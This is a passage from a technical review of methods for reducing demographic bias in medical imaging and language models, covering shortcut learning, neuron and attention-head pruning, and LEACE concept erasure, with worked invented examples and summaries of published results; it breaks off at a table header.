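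Other tests of whether a model uses the encoded attribute can also be unreliable. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a toolkit that combines 13 methods of detecting shortcuts, reports that three of them falsely detected a shortcut every time they were run on data without one. Its developers look for agreement between methods because none is reliable alone.

### Age as a shortcut in glaucoma

One model used age to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, because of how its dataset was assembled. The dataset, PAPILA, contains retinal photographs of 87 eyes with glaucoma and 333 healthy eyes, and the people with healthy eyes are younger. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased age and sex from the representations of three foundation models and retrained a glaucoma classifier on each. The AUROC fell by 0.032 to 0.090.

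That fall has two possible explanations. The classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or glaucoma and ageing may change the optic disc in similar ways, so that erasing age also erased real signs of disease. To distinguish them, Sharma paired each glaucomatous eye with a healthy eye from someone within two years of the same age. In the resulting 79 pairs, age no longer predicted the diagnosis. The classifiers still detected glaucoma, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80, but erasing age and sex no longer detectably reduced their performance. This suggests that age had helped only because the healthy people were younger, although a test with so few pairs could have missed a small overlap between the signs of ageing and disease.

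This is good evidence that the model uses age. It is also a clear reason to expect harm, because a healthy older patient would be more likely to get a false alarm. A maker could confirm that by comparing false-alarm rates across age groups before and after the edit.

Sharma found the same for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. After matching on age and sex, erasing them barely reduced performance. The matched test can show that age helped because the ill patients were older, but not whether ill patients will also be older where the device is used. Heart disease and glaucoma do become more common with age. A model that relies on the link between age and illness is using a real fact about its patients if the link is as strong in the clinic as in the training data, but it will make errors if the link is an accident of how the training patients were recruited.

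### Sex as real information in breast cancer

Removing an attribute can make care worse when a disease is much more common in one group. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give the example of breast cancer in men and women. Suppose a clinic scans 1,000 women, 200 of whom have cancer, and 1,000 men, 20 of whom do. A perfect classifier would flag 200 women and 20 men.

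Now suppose an edit removes sex so completely that no probe of any kind could recover it. The representations then have the same distribution for men and women, so the scores do too, and the classifier must flag equal shares of each. The table shows the fewest errors the classifier could make.

| Flagged in each group (invented data) | Women with cancer missed | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|
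| 20 | 180 | 0 |
| 110 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 0 | 180 |

Every row contains 180 errors. They follow from a theorem by Zhao and Gordon, which Petersen and colleagues cite. When a classifier flags equal shares of two groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 18 percentage points here. In the top row, the edited model misses 90% of cancers in women and none in men, even though its representation contains no information about sex.

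Linear erasure, as in LEACE, is less drastic because it equalises only the groups' average representations. But a linear head would then give men and women the same average raw score, even though cancer is ten times as common in the women.

### The argument against invariant representations

A less strict requirement is that representations be equal only among patients with the same diagnosis, so that the model represents ill women like ill men and healthy women like healthy men. This produces equal error rates, but Petersen and colleagues object that it is still too strict. It generally conflicts with calibration within each group, which requires that about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% are ill. It also removes real differences between patients with the same diagnosis. If the ill women in a dataset have more severe disease than the ill men, the model has to represent a severe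 case in a woman like a milder case in a man, so it treats women and men with equally severe disease differently.

A model's representations may match across groups in one dataset but not in another with a different mix of patients. An alternative is to require that the prediction stay the same if only the patient's sex were different. This requirement is hard to define, because somebody would have to decide whether the male version of a woman's X-ray keeps her organ sizes, body shape or form of the disease.

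Demographic invariance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. In the invented classifier, a lower threshold for group B closes the gap while the neuron still encodes the group, so invariance isn't necessary. The breast cancer example shows why it isn't sufficient either.

The best reply is that an edit can be useful without achieving invariance if it stops a model from relying on an association that will fail in practice, as the one in PAPILA might. Some evidence supports this. Askari and Golnari found that linear erasure reduced age-related underdiagnosis gaps in CheXpert, and *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) links demographic encoding to fairness gaps. Petersen and colleagues, who criticize strict invariance, accept that milder methods, including pruning, may help if developers tune them carefully.

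The reply is convincing when someone has shown that a model uses an attribute and that this causes errors, but it does not justify erasing an attribute just because a probe can detect it.

Some researchers try to keep the useful information in an attribute and discard the rest. For *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) trained an image model to hide sex, age and race, then fed the patient's recorded attributes back in at a later stage and set a separate threshold for each group. They report smaller gaps on CheXpert while maintaining accuracy. However, they had selected the training images to exaggerate the differences between groups, and a device built this way would need to know each patient's attributes. The method also relies on crude categories, such as "white" and "non-white". Petersen and colleagues argue that a model may do better with its own implicit encoding, which can capture the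 physical differences relevant to a disease and may suit patients who fall between the usual categories.

### Errors that these edits cannot reach

A gap between groups can exist even if a model makes no use of demographic information, sometimes because of the make-up of the test set. In CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues found that their model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients' scans and 20% of white patients'. When they resampled the test images so that the racial groups were alike in size, age and disease prevalence, both figures were 20%. Resampling did not remove a gap in detecting fluid around the lungs. Sensitivity was 71% for Black patients and 77% for white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% afterwards.

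The threshold is another cause. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUROC within either hospital, although the tests could have missed moderate differences. But false-alarm rates at the shared threshold differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The same pattern appeared with an image network whose weights were random. That network cannot have learned a bias, but it still passes on some racial information from the image, so the result does not rule out use of that information. An edit that shifts one group's scores might close such a gap, but so might a different threshold.

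Wrong labels are more serious, because they can make a failed edit look successful. Suppose doctors missed 50 of the 200 ill patients in group B, so the records list only 150 as ill. An edited model flags 135 of those 150 and 180 of the 200 ill patients in group A. Its measured sensitivity is 90% in both groups, so the gap appears to be zero. If the model also misses the 50 patients the doctors missed, its true sensitivity in group B is 67.5% (135 of 200). Erasing group membership from the model would not correct the labels. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct them either, and that someone would have to label the images again.

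Models also rely on cues other than demographics. A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray means a doctor has already made the diagnosis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that six models were all worse at detecting collapsed lungs in images without a drain. If one group tends to receive drains later, the model will miss more untreated disease in that group, and it would still use the drain as a cue after race, sex or age was erased.

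Finally, images may be less informative for some patients. Breast tissue can obscure part of a chest X-ray, and body fat can degrade an ultrasound scan. Petersen and colleagues argue that a model should be less confident when an image is harder to interpret. Erasing sex from the representation cannot restore detail that the scan did not capture, and forcing equal representations could hide that the detail is missing.

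## Can pruning neurons remove bias?

Pruning neurons can narrow a performance gap between groups on data similar to that used to choose the neurons. In the main clinical study, however, the gap narrowed mostly because the model got worse for the group it had served better. In a language model, much of the benefit disappeared when the task changed. The clinical experiments used skin images, X-rays, pathology reports and hospital notes, while the others tested general language models on non-medical tasks. All the experiments used research models, not authorised devices.

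### Scoring and removing units

Pruning methods differ in detail, but most follow the same loop:

1. Choose a measure of bias, such as the underdiagnosis gap, and a measure of accuracy.
2. Score each unit by how much both measures change without it. A unit can be a single weight, a neuron or a larger component.
3. Switch off the units that add most to the bias and least to the accuracy.
4. Measure again, and repeat until the gap is small enough or the accuracy falls too far.

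Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, describe the simplest way to score a unit:

bias score = bias of the full model − bias of the model without the unit

A positive score means that removing the unit reduces bias. The same subtraction with accuracy gives the cost of removing it.

Suppose the invented chest X-ray classifier computes its score as 0.4 + 0.2a + 0.2b − 0.2c. Neuron a outputs 1 if the image shows any apparent sign of disease, neuron b outputs 1 if the signs look strong, and neuron c outputs 1 if the patient belongs to group B. Otherwise each outputs 0. The table shows the effect of setting each neuron to zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity over all patients, and 50% is no better than guessing.

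| Neuron removed (invented data) | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Gap (points) | Bias score | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | 20 | – | 82.5% |
| a | 70% | 0% | 70 | −50 | 65% |
| b | 90% | 0% | 90 | −70 | 67.5% |
| c | 90% | 90% | 0 | +20 | 85% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0 | +20 | 50% |

Neuron c is the one to prune, because removing it closes the gap, as before, and slightly raises balanced accuracy. Removing a or b widens the gap, because scores in group B are already so low that nobody there would then reach the threshold. Removing all three neurons also closes the gap (last row), but only because the model then misses every ill patient in both groups, so accuracy has to be part of the decision.

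### FairPrune on skin images

Testing units one at a time is slow in a network with millions of weights, so many methods estimate the effect instead. FairPrune, the early clinical example from Wu and colleagues, estimates how much the model's error in each group would rise if a given weight were zero. For a weight θ the estimate is ½hθ², where h measures how sharply the error curves as the weight changes. This assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that the effects of separate weights simply add up. The score for each weight is then:

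s = ½θ²(h_worse − β·h_better)

Here h_worse comes from the group the model serves worse, h_better comes from the other group, and β sets how much the second term counts. FairPrune removes the weights with the lowest scores, which matter little to the worse-served group and a lot to the better-served one. The method therefore favors removals that raise the error in the better-served group.

Wu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, which they grouped by light or dark skin. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions in nine diagnostic categories, which they grouped by sex. They removed 35% of the weights for Fitzpatrick-17k and 50% for ISIC 2019. In the table, recall is sensitivity averaged over the conditions.

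| Dataset and group | Recall before pruning | Recall after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k, dark skin | 58.1% | 51.9% |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, light skin | 49.5% | 47.7% |
| ISIC 2019, women | 73.3% | 67.4% |
| ISIC 2019, men | 68.4% | 67.5% |

The gap fell from 8.6 points to 4.2 on Fitzpatrick-17k and from 4.9 to 0.1 on ISIC 2019. Scoring by group seems to explain most of the drop, because pruning the same share of weights without regard to group left gaps of 7.6 and 5.6 points.

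But recall fell in all four groups. The gaps narrowed because recall fell most for women and patients with dark skin, the groups these models had served better. Precision, the share of the models' diagnoses that were correct, barely changed. A maker proposing such an edit would have to explain to a regulator why the device is safer even though it misses more disease in every group.

The average gap also hides differences between conditions. When Wu and colleagues combined the recall gaps for the individual conditions in Fitzpatrick-17k, pruning reduced the total only from 0.361 to 0.330. They took their test images at random from the same datasets as the training images, so they did not test pruning on images from a new hospital. They also did not test whether further training would restore the gap.

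### Other clinical results

*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) uses the same two datasets but removes whole channels, which are groups of weights that detect one visual pattern. It reports a better balance of accuracy and fairness than several existing methods achieved without channel pruning.

Pruning made little difference in a model that reads pathology reports and identifies where a cancer began. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* looked for features that the model shared with a second model trained to predict race. It found few, and they mattered far more for locating the cancer (an importance of 0.40) than for predicting race (0.06). Removing them changed performance by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups. The smaller groups had too few patients for a precise estimate.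 This is consistent with the evidence that a feature can be linked to race without causing a performance gap.

Accuracy can fall much further when the initial bias is large. Marcinkevičs and colleagues, who had limited success with pneumonia detection, also pruned networks trained on synthetic, non-clinical data. They measured bias as the difference in how often the model gave a positive result for two groups. When that difference started at 3 percentage points, pruning cut it to 1 and lowered balanced accuracy from 87% to 84%. When it started at 23 points, pruning cut it to 9, but balanced accuracy fell to 58%, not far above guessing. Some loss was probably unavoidable, for the same reason as in the breast cancer example.

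### Pruning in one setting, testing in another

In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruning chosen for one task would reduce bias in another. In a non-clinical experiment, they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, what initial offer a buyer should make for a product such as a car or a bicycle, and varied only the seller's name. They used 64 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people, and ran each prompt 100 times. From 30 products, they kept the ten with the largest racial differences.

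The bias score was the average offer recommended for sellers with Black-associated names minus the average for sellers with white-associated names, divided by the standard deviation. The unpruned model scored −0.59, meaning it recommended lower offers on average to sellers with Black-associated names.

The researchers compared neurons with attention heads, the components that control how much each word's representation draws on earlier words. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights and adding the results over the prompt. They then pruned neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated names. They scored each attention head by the highest attention from any later word to the name.

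They chose the units in three ways, each further from the test prompt, and always tested on the ten purchase prompts.

| Where the researchers found the units | Bias after pruning neurons | Bias after pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

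Pruning neurons almost eliminated the bias when the researchers chose and tested them on the same prompt, but Ma and colleagues say this may reflect overfitting. Pruning removed about two thirds of the bias when they chose the neurons using other products, and 37% when they chose them using other kinds of task. Pruning attention heads chosen using other kinds of task removed only 3%.

Part of this decline may have occurred because fewer neurons were pruned. For the wider tests, the researchers pruned only neurons that appeared in every set from the other prompts, and pruning fewer neurons would probably have less effect in any setting. A test that pruned equal numbers of neurons would separate the effect of context from the effect of number. There is independent evidence that context matters, however, since only 12% to 16% of the neurons chosen for another task also appeared in the set for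 a given purchase prompt. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model has no universal "bias neuron", and argue from this that companies deploying a model should bear legal responsibility for its bias.

Pruning had small side effects by the study's own measure, with at least 98% of answers still numbers within the unpruned model's range. This check is narrow, because a model could give plausible prices but have lost other abilities.

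A chest X-ray classifier with one fixed task resembles the favourable case in this study, as long as its patients and images stay similar. A generative device that drafts reports, answers questions and suggests follow-up is closer to the unfavourable case. Its maker could not assume that pruning tested on one of those tasks had reduced bias in the others.

### Locating bias without removing it

*Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) searched for bias neurons in three small language models. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed, on average, between the two sentences in a pair. They then set between one and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

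The pruned model was tested on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions give too little information to answer, and others contain the answer. A positive bias score means the model's answers lean towards a stereotype.

| Model and neurons removed (religion) | Bias, too little information | Bias, answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
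| Llama-3.2-1B, 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing five neurons from the smaller model reduced one measure of bias and raised the other, and removing 40 raised both. Removing 20 from the larger model greatly reduced one measure and reversed the other, so that the model leaned against the stereotype. The researchers present this as evidence that they located neurons involved in bias, not that they removed the bias.

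The results were so erratic because their score measures how strongly a neuron reacts to a change of group, but not in which direction it pushes the answer. In the invented classifier, a neuron that subtracted 0.2 from group B's scores would be rated equally with one that added 0.2, and removing the one that added 0.2 would make the underdiagnosis worse.

Even the claim to have located bias needs stronger evidence. The researchers list no tests in which they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so they cannot show how much of the change came from removing those particular neurons. In Salamandra-2B, another of the models, removing neurons chosen for age also shifted the religion scores by several points.

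The researchers checked four edits of Llama-3.2-1B for side effects. On average, the edited models kept 99.49% of the original's performance on general tests of language and reasoning. This is reassuring about those abilities but is weak evidence about fairness. *Less Is More?* (2025), a study of language models that summarise opinions, reports that removing more parameters can make the summaries less fair even when performance is maintained. A maker should therefore repeat its subgroup tests even if it prunes a device only to make it smaller or faster.

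### Attention heads

Attention heads are an attractive target because a language model has far fewer heads than neurons, but the effects of removing them do not simply add up. Dasu and colleagues point out that removing either of two heads might reduce bias while removing both does not. Trying every combination is impossible in a model with over a thousand heads, so they trained a small network to predict the effect of each combination and guide their search. They measured bias as the difference between groups in how toxic the generated text was. Across six language models, their method cut gender bias by up to 40%.

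Removing whole attention heads can damage a model's language ability. *FORGE* (2026) reports that this method reduced bias by 73.9% in GPT-2, an old and small language model, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, by 19.2%. FORGE's own technique, which makes small targeted changes to the weights, reduced bias by 94.1% and raised perplexity by 3.1%, although this comparison comes from its developers. In a pilot with four models, *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) found that removing only a small part of each selected head's output reduced a measure of gender stereotyping in all four and preserved language quality better than removing the whole head.

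*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) reached a more sceptical result after testing a published method for finding biased attention heads on two larger models. The test questions asked the model to choose between two social groups, and Alam counted any choice as unfair. No set of supposedly biased heads produced a genuine reduction in unfair answers. In one test the unfairness rate appeared to fall by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify.

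The method could still detect real effects, because removing heads chosen for the opposite behaviour reliably made the models refuse less often. Alam also removed random sets of heads from the same layers. In one model, unfairness rates after random removal ranged from 64% to 100%, compared with 76% without pruning, so comparing a chosen set with a single random set would provide almost no evidence.

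Both warnings apply to generative clinical devices. A maker that counted garbled reports as unbiased could mistake damage for an improvement. A convincing test would compare the effect of pruning the chosen units with the effect of pruning at least ten random sets of the same size.

### Why pruning fails

Permanently pruning a neuron to remove bias can also remove useful information, because a single neuron can serve several functions. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* that a neuron which contributes to a biased answer in one conversation may carry ordinary factual information in another. They propose reversible pruning instead. Another language model scores the conversation for bias, and the method temporarily weakens the responsible neurons while the model writes its reply.

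On BBQ, reversible pruning left less bias than permanent pruning in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered two language models and six attributes. In DeepSeek-Chat-7B, permanent pruning raised religious bias from 33.7% of answers to 44.5%, while reversible pruning lowered it to 21.8%. These tests were not clinical. The published formula is also puzzling, because it weakens the neurons less as the bias score rises, the opposite of the stated aim. A device that used this approach would depend on the bias detector as well as the edited model, so its maker would need to test what happens when the detector misses bias.

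Bias can also be spread over many units. Suppose four neurons in the invented classifier each subtract 0.05 from group B's scores, instead of one subtracting 0.2. Removing any one raises the scores of the 40 ill patients at 0.4 to only 0.45, so the model still misses them and the gap stays at 20 points. Each neuron therefore gets a bias score of zero, and a method that tests units one at a time would find nothing to prune, even though removing any two would close the gap.

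In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) gave three language models sentences from hospital notes that mentioned a patient's language or country, and asked them to infer the patient's race. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the contribution of selected neurons, a stronger edit than switching them off. Reversing neurons linked to explicit racial terms corrected about 80% of these errors. Reversing those linked to countries and languages had less effect, probably because other parts of the network compensated.

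The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The model could choose only among white, Black and Asian, so suppressing "Asian" left two answers, one of them correct. Hu and colleagues applied the edit to patients whose race the model had already got wrong, so the result does not show how many correct answers the edit would have made wrong. The notes were real, but inferring race is not a clinical task, and they did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or choice of treatment.

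## Can a demographic attribute be erased from a model's representations?

A maker can erase a demographic attribute from a model's representations so that linear predictors can no longer recover it, but more flexible predictors often still can. Concept erasure edits the whole representation at once, so it can remove a signal spread over hundreds of units, which neuron-by-neuron pruning would miss. In the main clinical test, erasing sex, race and age together narrowed the underdiagnosis gap for younger patients but reversed it for the oldest. When a disease is more common in one group, it is mathematically impossible to remove the attribute both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis while keeping a linear signal of the disease. All the experiments described here used research models, not authorised devices.

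### Removing one direction at a time

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early erasure method called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear predictor of the attribute, then removes the part of the representation that lies along the direction the predictor relies on. A new predictor can usually still detect the attribute less accurately from other directions, so the method repeats these steps until no linear predictor does better than always guessing the most common group.

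The researchers first tried to remove gender from numerical representations of English words. After 35 rounds, a linear predictor's accuracy at identifying gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still identify it with 85.0% accuracy. They also tested a model that predicts people's jobs from short biographies. After 300 rounds, the average difference in sensitivity between men and women had roughly halved, from 0.184 to 0.095, and the model's accuracy had fallen from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some loss of accuracy is expected because each round removes another direction from the representations, and some of those directions also help to predict the job.

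### How LEACE works

LEACE does the same job in a single calculation. It replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the average representation over all patients.
- W is a "whitening" matrix, which rescales the representation so that every direction varies equally and no two numbers are correlated. It equals Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations.
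- P is a projection that keeps only the directions, in the whitened space, that vary with the attribute. For an attribute with two values there is at most one such direction.
- W⁻¹ reverses the whitening. If some directions do not vary at all, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

The formula whitens a patient's representation, isolates the part linked to the attribute, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. Whitening makes this the smallest possible edit, measured by the average squared change.

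A representation with only two numbers shows why. Suppose x₁ is 2 if the image shows signs of disease and 0 otherwise, and x₂ depends on both signs of disease and group membership. The four kinds of patient below are equally common.

| Patient (invented data) | Original (x₁, x₂) | After LEACE | After flattening x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, no signs | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Group A, signs | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
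| Group B, no signs | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Group B, signs | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |

At first the average is (1, 1) in group A and (1, 3) in group B, and the difference x₂ − x₁ identifies the group perfectly. The formula subtracts x₂ − x₁ − 1 from x₂, which removes the part of x₂ that cannot be predicted from x₁. Both groups then average (1, 2), and x₂ still distinguishes patients with signs of disease from those without. Setting x₂ to its average for everyone would also hide the group, but x₂ would then contain no information about disease. The average squared change would be 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

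A maker can fit the eraser on patients whose group is known, then apply the same formula to new patients without knowing their group. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a variant that uses each patient's recorded group to make an even smaller edit. EleutherAI, whose researchers helped develop LEACE, warns that this variant can increase the information available to nonlinear predictors and advises against training deep networks on its output.

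### What linear guardedness promises

Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at the erased attribute. *LEACE* gives several equivalent conditions, including that the groups have equal average representations, that no number in the representation covaries with the attribute, and that every linear score has the same average in each group. The last condition is the most relevant to a medical device, because a linear head produces such a score.

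Two groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that after erasure a score is 1 for half of group A and 3 for the other half, while everyone in group B scores 2. Both groups average 2, so the score is linearly guarded. A device that flags scores above 2.5 would still flag half of group A and nobody in group B. A nonlinear predictor could also identify every patient's group by checking whether the score is 2.

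The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. In new patients the group averages will differ slightly, and a probe may detect the difference. Even in the original data, an attribute that is unreadable across everyone can still be readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is hidden overall but not among nurses. To reduce this problem, they trained the predictor in each round on people from a single randomly chosen profession. The clinical equivalent would be to remove information about sex separately among patients with and without a disease.

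Removing an attribute from a representation does not ensure equal error rates. *LEACE* reports that erasing gender from the representations of the biographies cut the gap in sensitivity between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 when the job classifier was left unchanged. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could recover gender from them.

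### Erasing sex, race and age from chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari provide the most direct clinical evidence on erasure. They mainly studied whether demographic encoding makes it easier to discover whose X-rays a model was trained on, and found that it did not. Erasure left that privacy risk unchanged but did affect diagnosis.

The researchers sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert and used 10,500 to train disease classifiers, 1,500 to set a threshold for each finding, and 3,000 for testing. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of two foundation models: RAD-DINO, trained on chest X-rays, and BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images paired with text. The disease classifiers were small neural networks trained on the frozen embeddings. The researchers repeated the experiment three times with different random splits of the same patients.

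The table gives the average underdiagnosis gaps in percentage points. Age gaps are relative to patients aged 60 to 80, and a positive number means the classifier missed more disease in the named group.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 80 and over | −2.7 | +3.5 | – | – |
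| Black, relative to white | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The gap for patients under 40 narrowed in all three BiomedCLIP runs, by an average of 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 15.3). The average reduction for RAD-DINO was 3.5 points (2.7 to 4.2). These intervals are crude because each is based on three runs that share many of the same patients.

The effect on race is much less certain. The BiomedCLIP gap between Black and white patients fell by about half, but the confidence interval included zero, so the fall may be due to chance. The RAD-DINO gap hardly changed.

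Before age was erased, the BiomedCLIP classifier missed less disease in patients aged 80 and over than in those aged 60 to 80. Afterwards, it missed more. The original classifier plausibly treated youth as a sign of health and old age as a sign of illness. Removing age would then reduce missed disease in younger patients but increase it in the oldest. A maker that reported only the improvement in patients under 40 would conceal a new risk to patients aged 80 and over.

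Erasure also lowered the average AUROC slightly, by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. Askari and Golnari report the gaps in underdiagnosis rate between groups, but not the rate for each group. The gap for younger patients could therefore have narrowed partly because the classifier missed more disease in patients aged 60 to 80. FairPrune similarly narrowed its gaps by losing more sensitivity in the better-served group.

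### What nonlinear probes could still read

After erasing the attributes, the researchers trained new linear and nonlinear probes to predict them. The nonlinear probes were neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Model and attribute | Linear, before | Linear, after | Nonlinear, before | Nonlinear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
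| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |

The nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. Even the linear probe reached 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest that this is because they fitted the eraser on individual X-rays but trained the probes on each patient's average embedding.

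The remaining nonlinear information matters because the disease classifiers were also nonlinear, so the LEACE guarantee did not cover them. This may explain why erasure helped younger patients less with RAD-DINO than with BiomedCLIP. Age could still be predicted from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 for BiomedCLIP, so the RAD-DINO classifiers had more age information left to use. With only two models, though, the difference could have another cause.

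The researchers also fitted the eraser on all 15,000 patients, including those in the test set. They did this to study the effect of removing the information, and say that this version of the eraser should not be deployed. A real device would have to apply an eraser fitted on earlier patients to new patients, and the erasure would probably be less complete. The experiment also doesn't cover devices whose makers fine-tune the entire foundation model. RAD-DINO's original training data included CheXpert images, so its results are less representative of a model applied to new data.

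### Why erasure cannot satisfy both goals

Erasing an attribute across all patients can create new differences between patients with the same diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable whenever the disease is associated with the attribute and the representation keeps a linear signal of the disease. The paper measures the association as the disease's prevalence in one group minus its prevalence in the other.

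Suppose a disease affects 30% of the women at a clinic and 10% of the men, so the association is 0.2. A linear score averages 0.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, regardless of sex. The score then averages 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for women and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 for men. The difference of 0.12 arises only because the disease is more common among the women.

LEACE removes that difference, because linear guardedness requires the same average score in both groups. It could do this by lowering every woman's score by 0.06 and raising every man's by 0.06. Ill women would then average 0.74 and ill men 0.86. The average score would be the same for both sexes overall, but would differ between women and men who are equally ill.

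The general argument follows the same steps. If a score's average depends only on whether the patient is ill, the two groups' averages differ by

association × (average score when ill − average score when healthy)

Linear guardedness sets this product to zero. If the association isn't zero, the term in brackets must be zero, so the score has the same average for ill and healthy patients. An eraser that preserves a linear signal of disease must therefore leave a linear signal of the attribute among the ill, the healthy or both. He and colleagues prove a similar result for perfect erasure, after which no predictor can recover anything about the attribute from the representation alone. If the representation is still useful for diagnosis, it must contain some information about the attribute once the diagnosis is known.

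This sharpens Petersen and colleagues' objection to demographic invariance. The underdiagnosis gap compares ill patients in one group with ill patients in another, and erasing the attribute across the whole population can push their scores apart.

### How much the conflict costs

He and colleagues also derived a formula for the cost to a linear classifier. In its simplest form, it assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that ill and healthy patients are equally far apart in both groups. It also assumes that erasure does nothing except shift the two groups relative to each other. If the AUROC within each group is Φ(q), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROCs between the groups become

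Φ((1 − association) × q) and Φ((1 + association) × q)

The first figure compares ill patients from the group with more disease to healthy patients from the other group. The second reverses the groups. Without the shift, both would equal the AUROC within each group.

With an AUROC of 0.85 within each group, q is about 1.036. For an association of 0.2, the first figure is Φ(0.829), or about 0.80, and the second is Φ(1.244), or about 0.89. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions, with a shared threshold set to detect 80% of ill patients in the group with less disease.

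| Association | Ill from the group with more disease, healthy from the other | Ill from the group with less disease, healthy from the other | Sensitivity in the group with more disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 39% |

When the association between the attribute and the disease is 0.2, erasure creates an underdiagnosis gap of 9 points in a classifier that had none, and it harms the group with more disease. At 0.05, the benefit of removing a harmful shortcut could easily outweigh this effect. A device maker can estimate the association from its own patient records before deciding whether to erase the attribute.

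### A test with chest tubes

To test the theory, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. They trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung and tried to erase information about whether a chest tube, the drain doctors use to treat the condition, was present. They wanted to stop shared embeddings from revealing patients' treatment rather than a demographic attribute, but the mathematics is the same for sex or race.

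| X-rays | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube | 1,253 | 170 | 1,423 |
| No chest tube | 1,943 | 15,871 | 17,814 |

The lung had collapsed in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88%) and in 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (11%). The difference between these rates, 0.77, is a much stronger association than most diseases have with a patient's race or sex, so the results show an extreme case of the conflict.

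The researchers fitted each eraser on one set of patients and tested it on others. The next table gives the predictors' AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO. The rows for treated and untreated collapsed lungs compare each group with images that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube. In the last two rows, the predictors also receive the diagnosis and must distinguish between patients who share it.

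| Task | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional |
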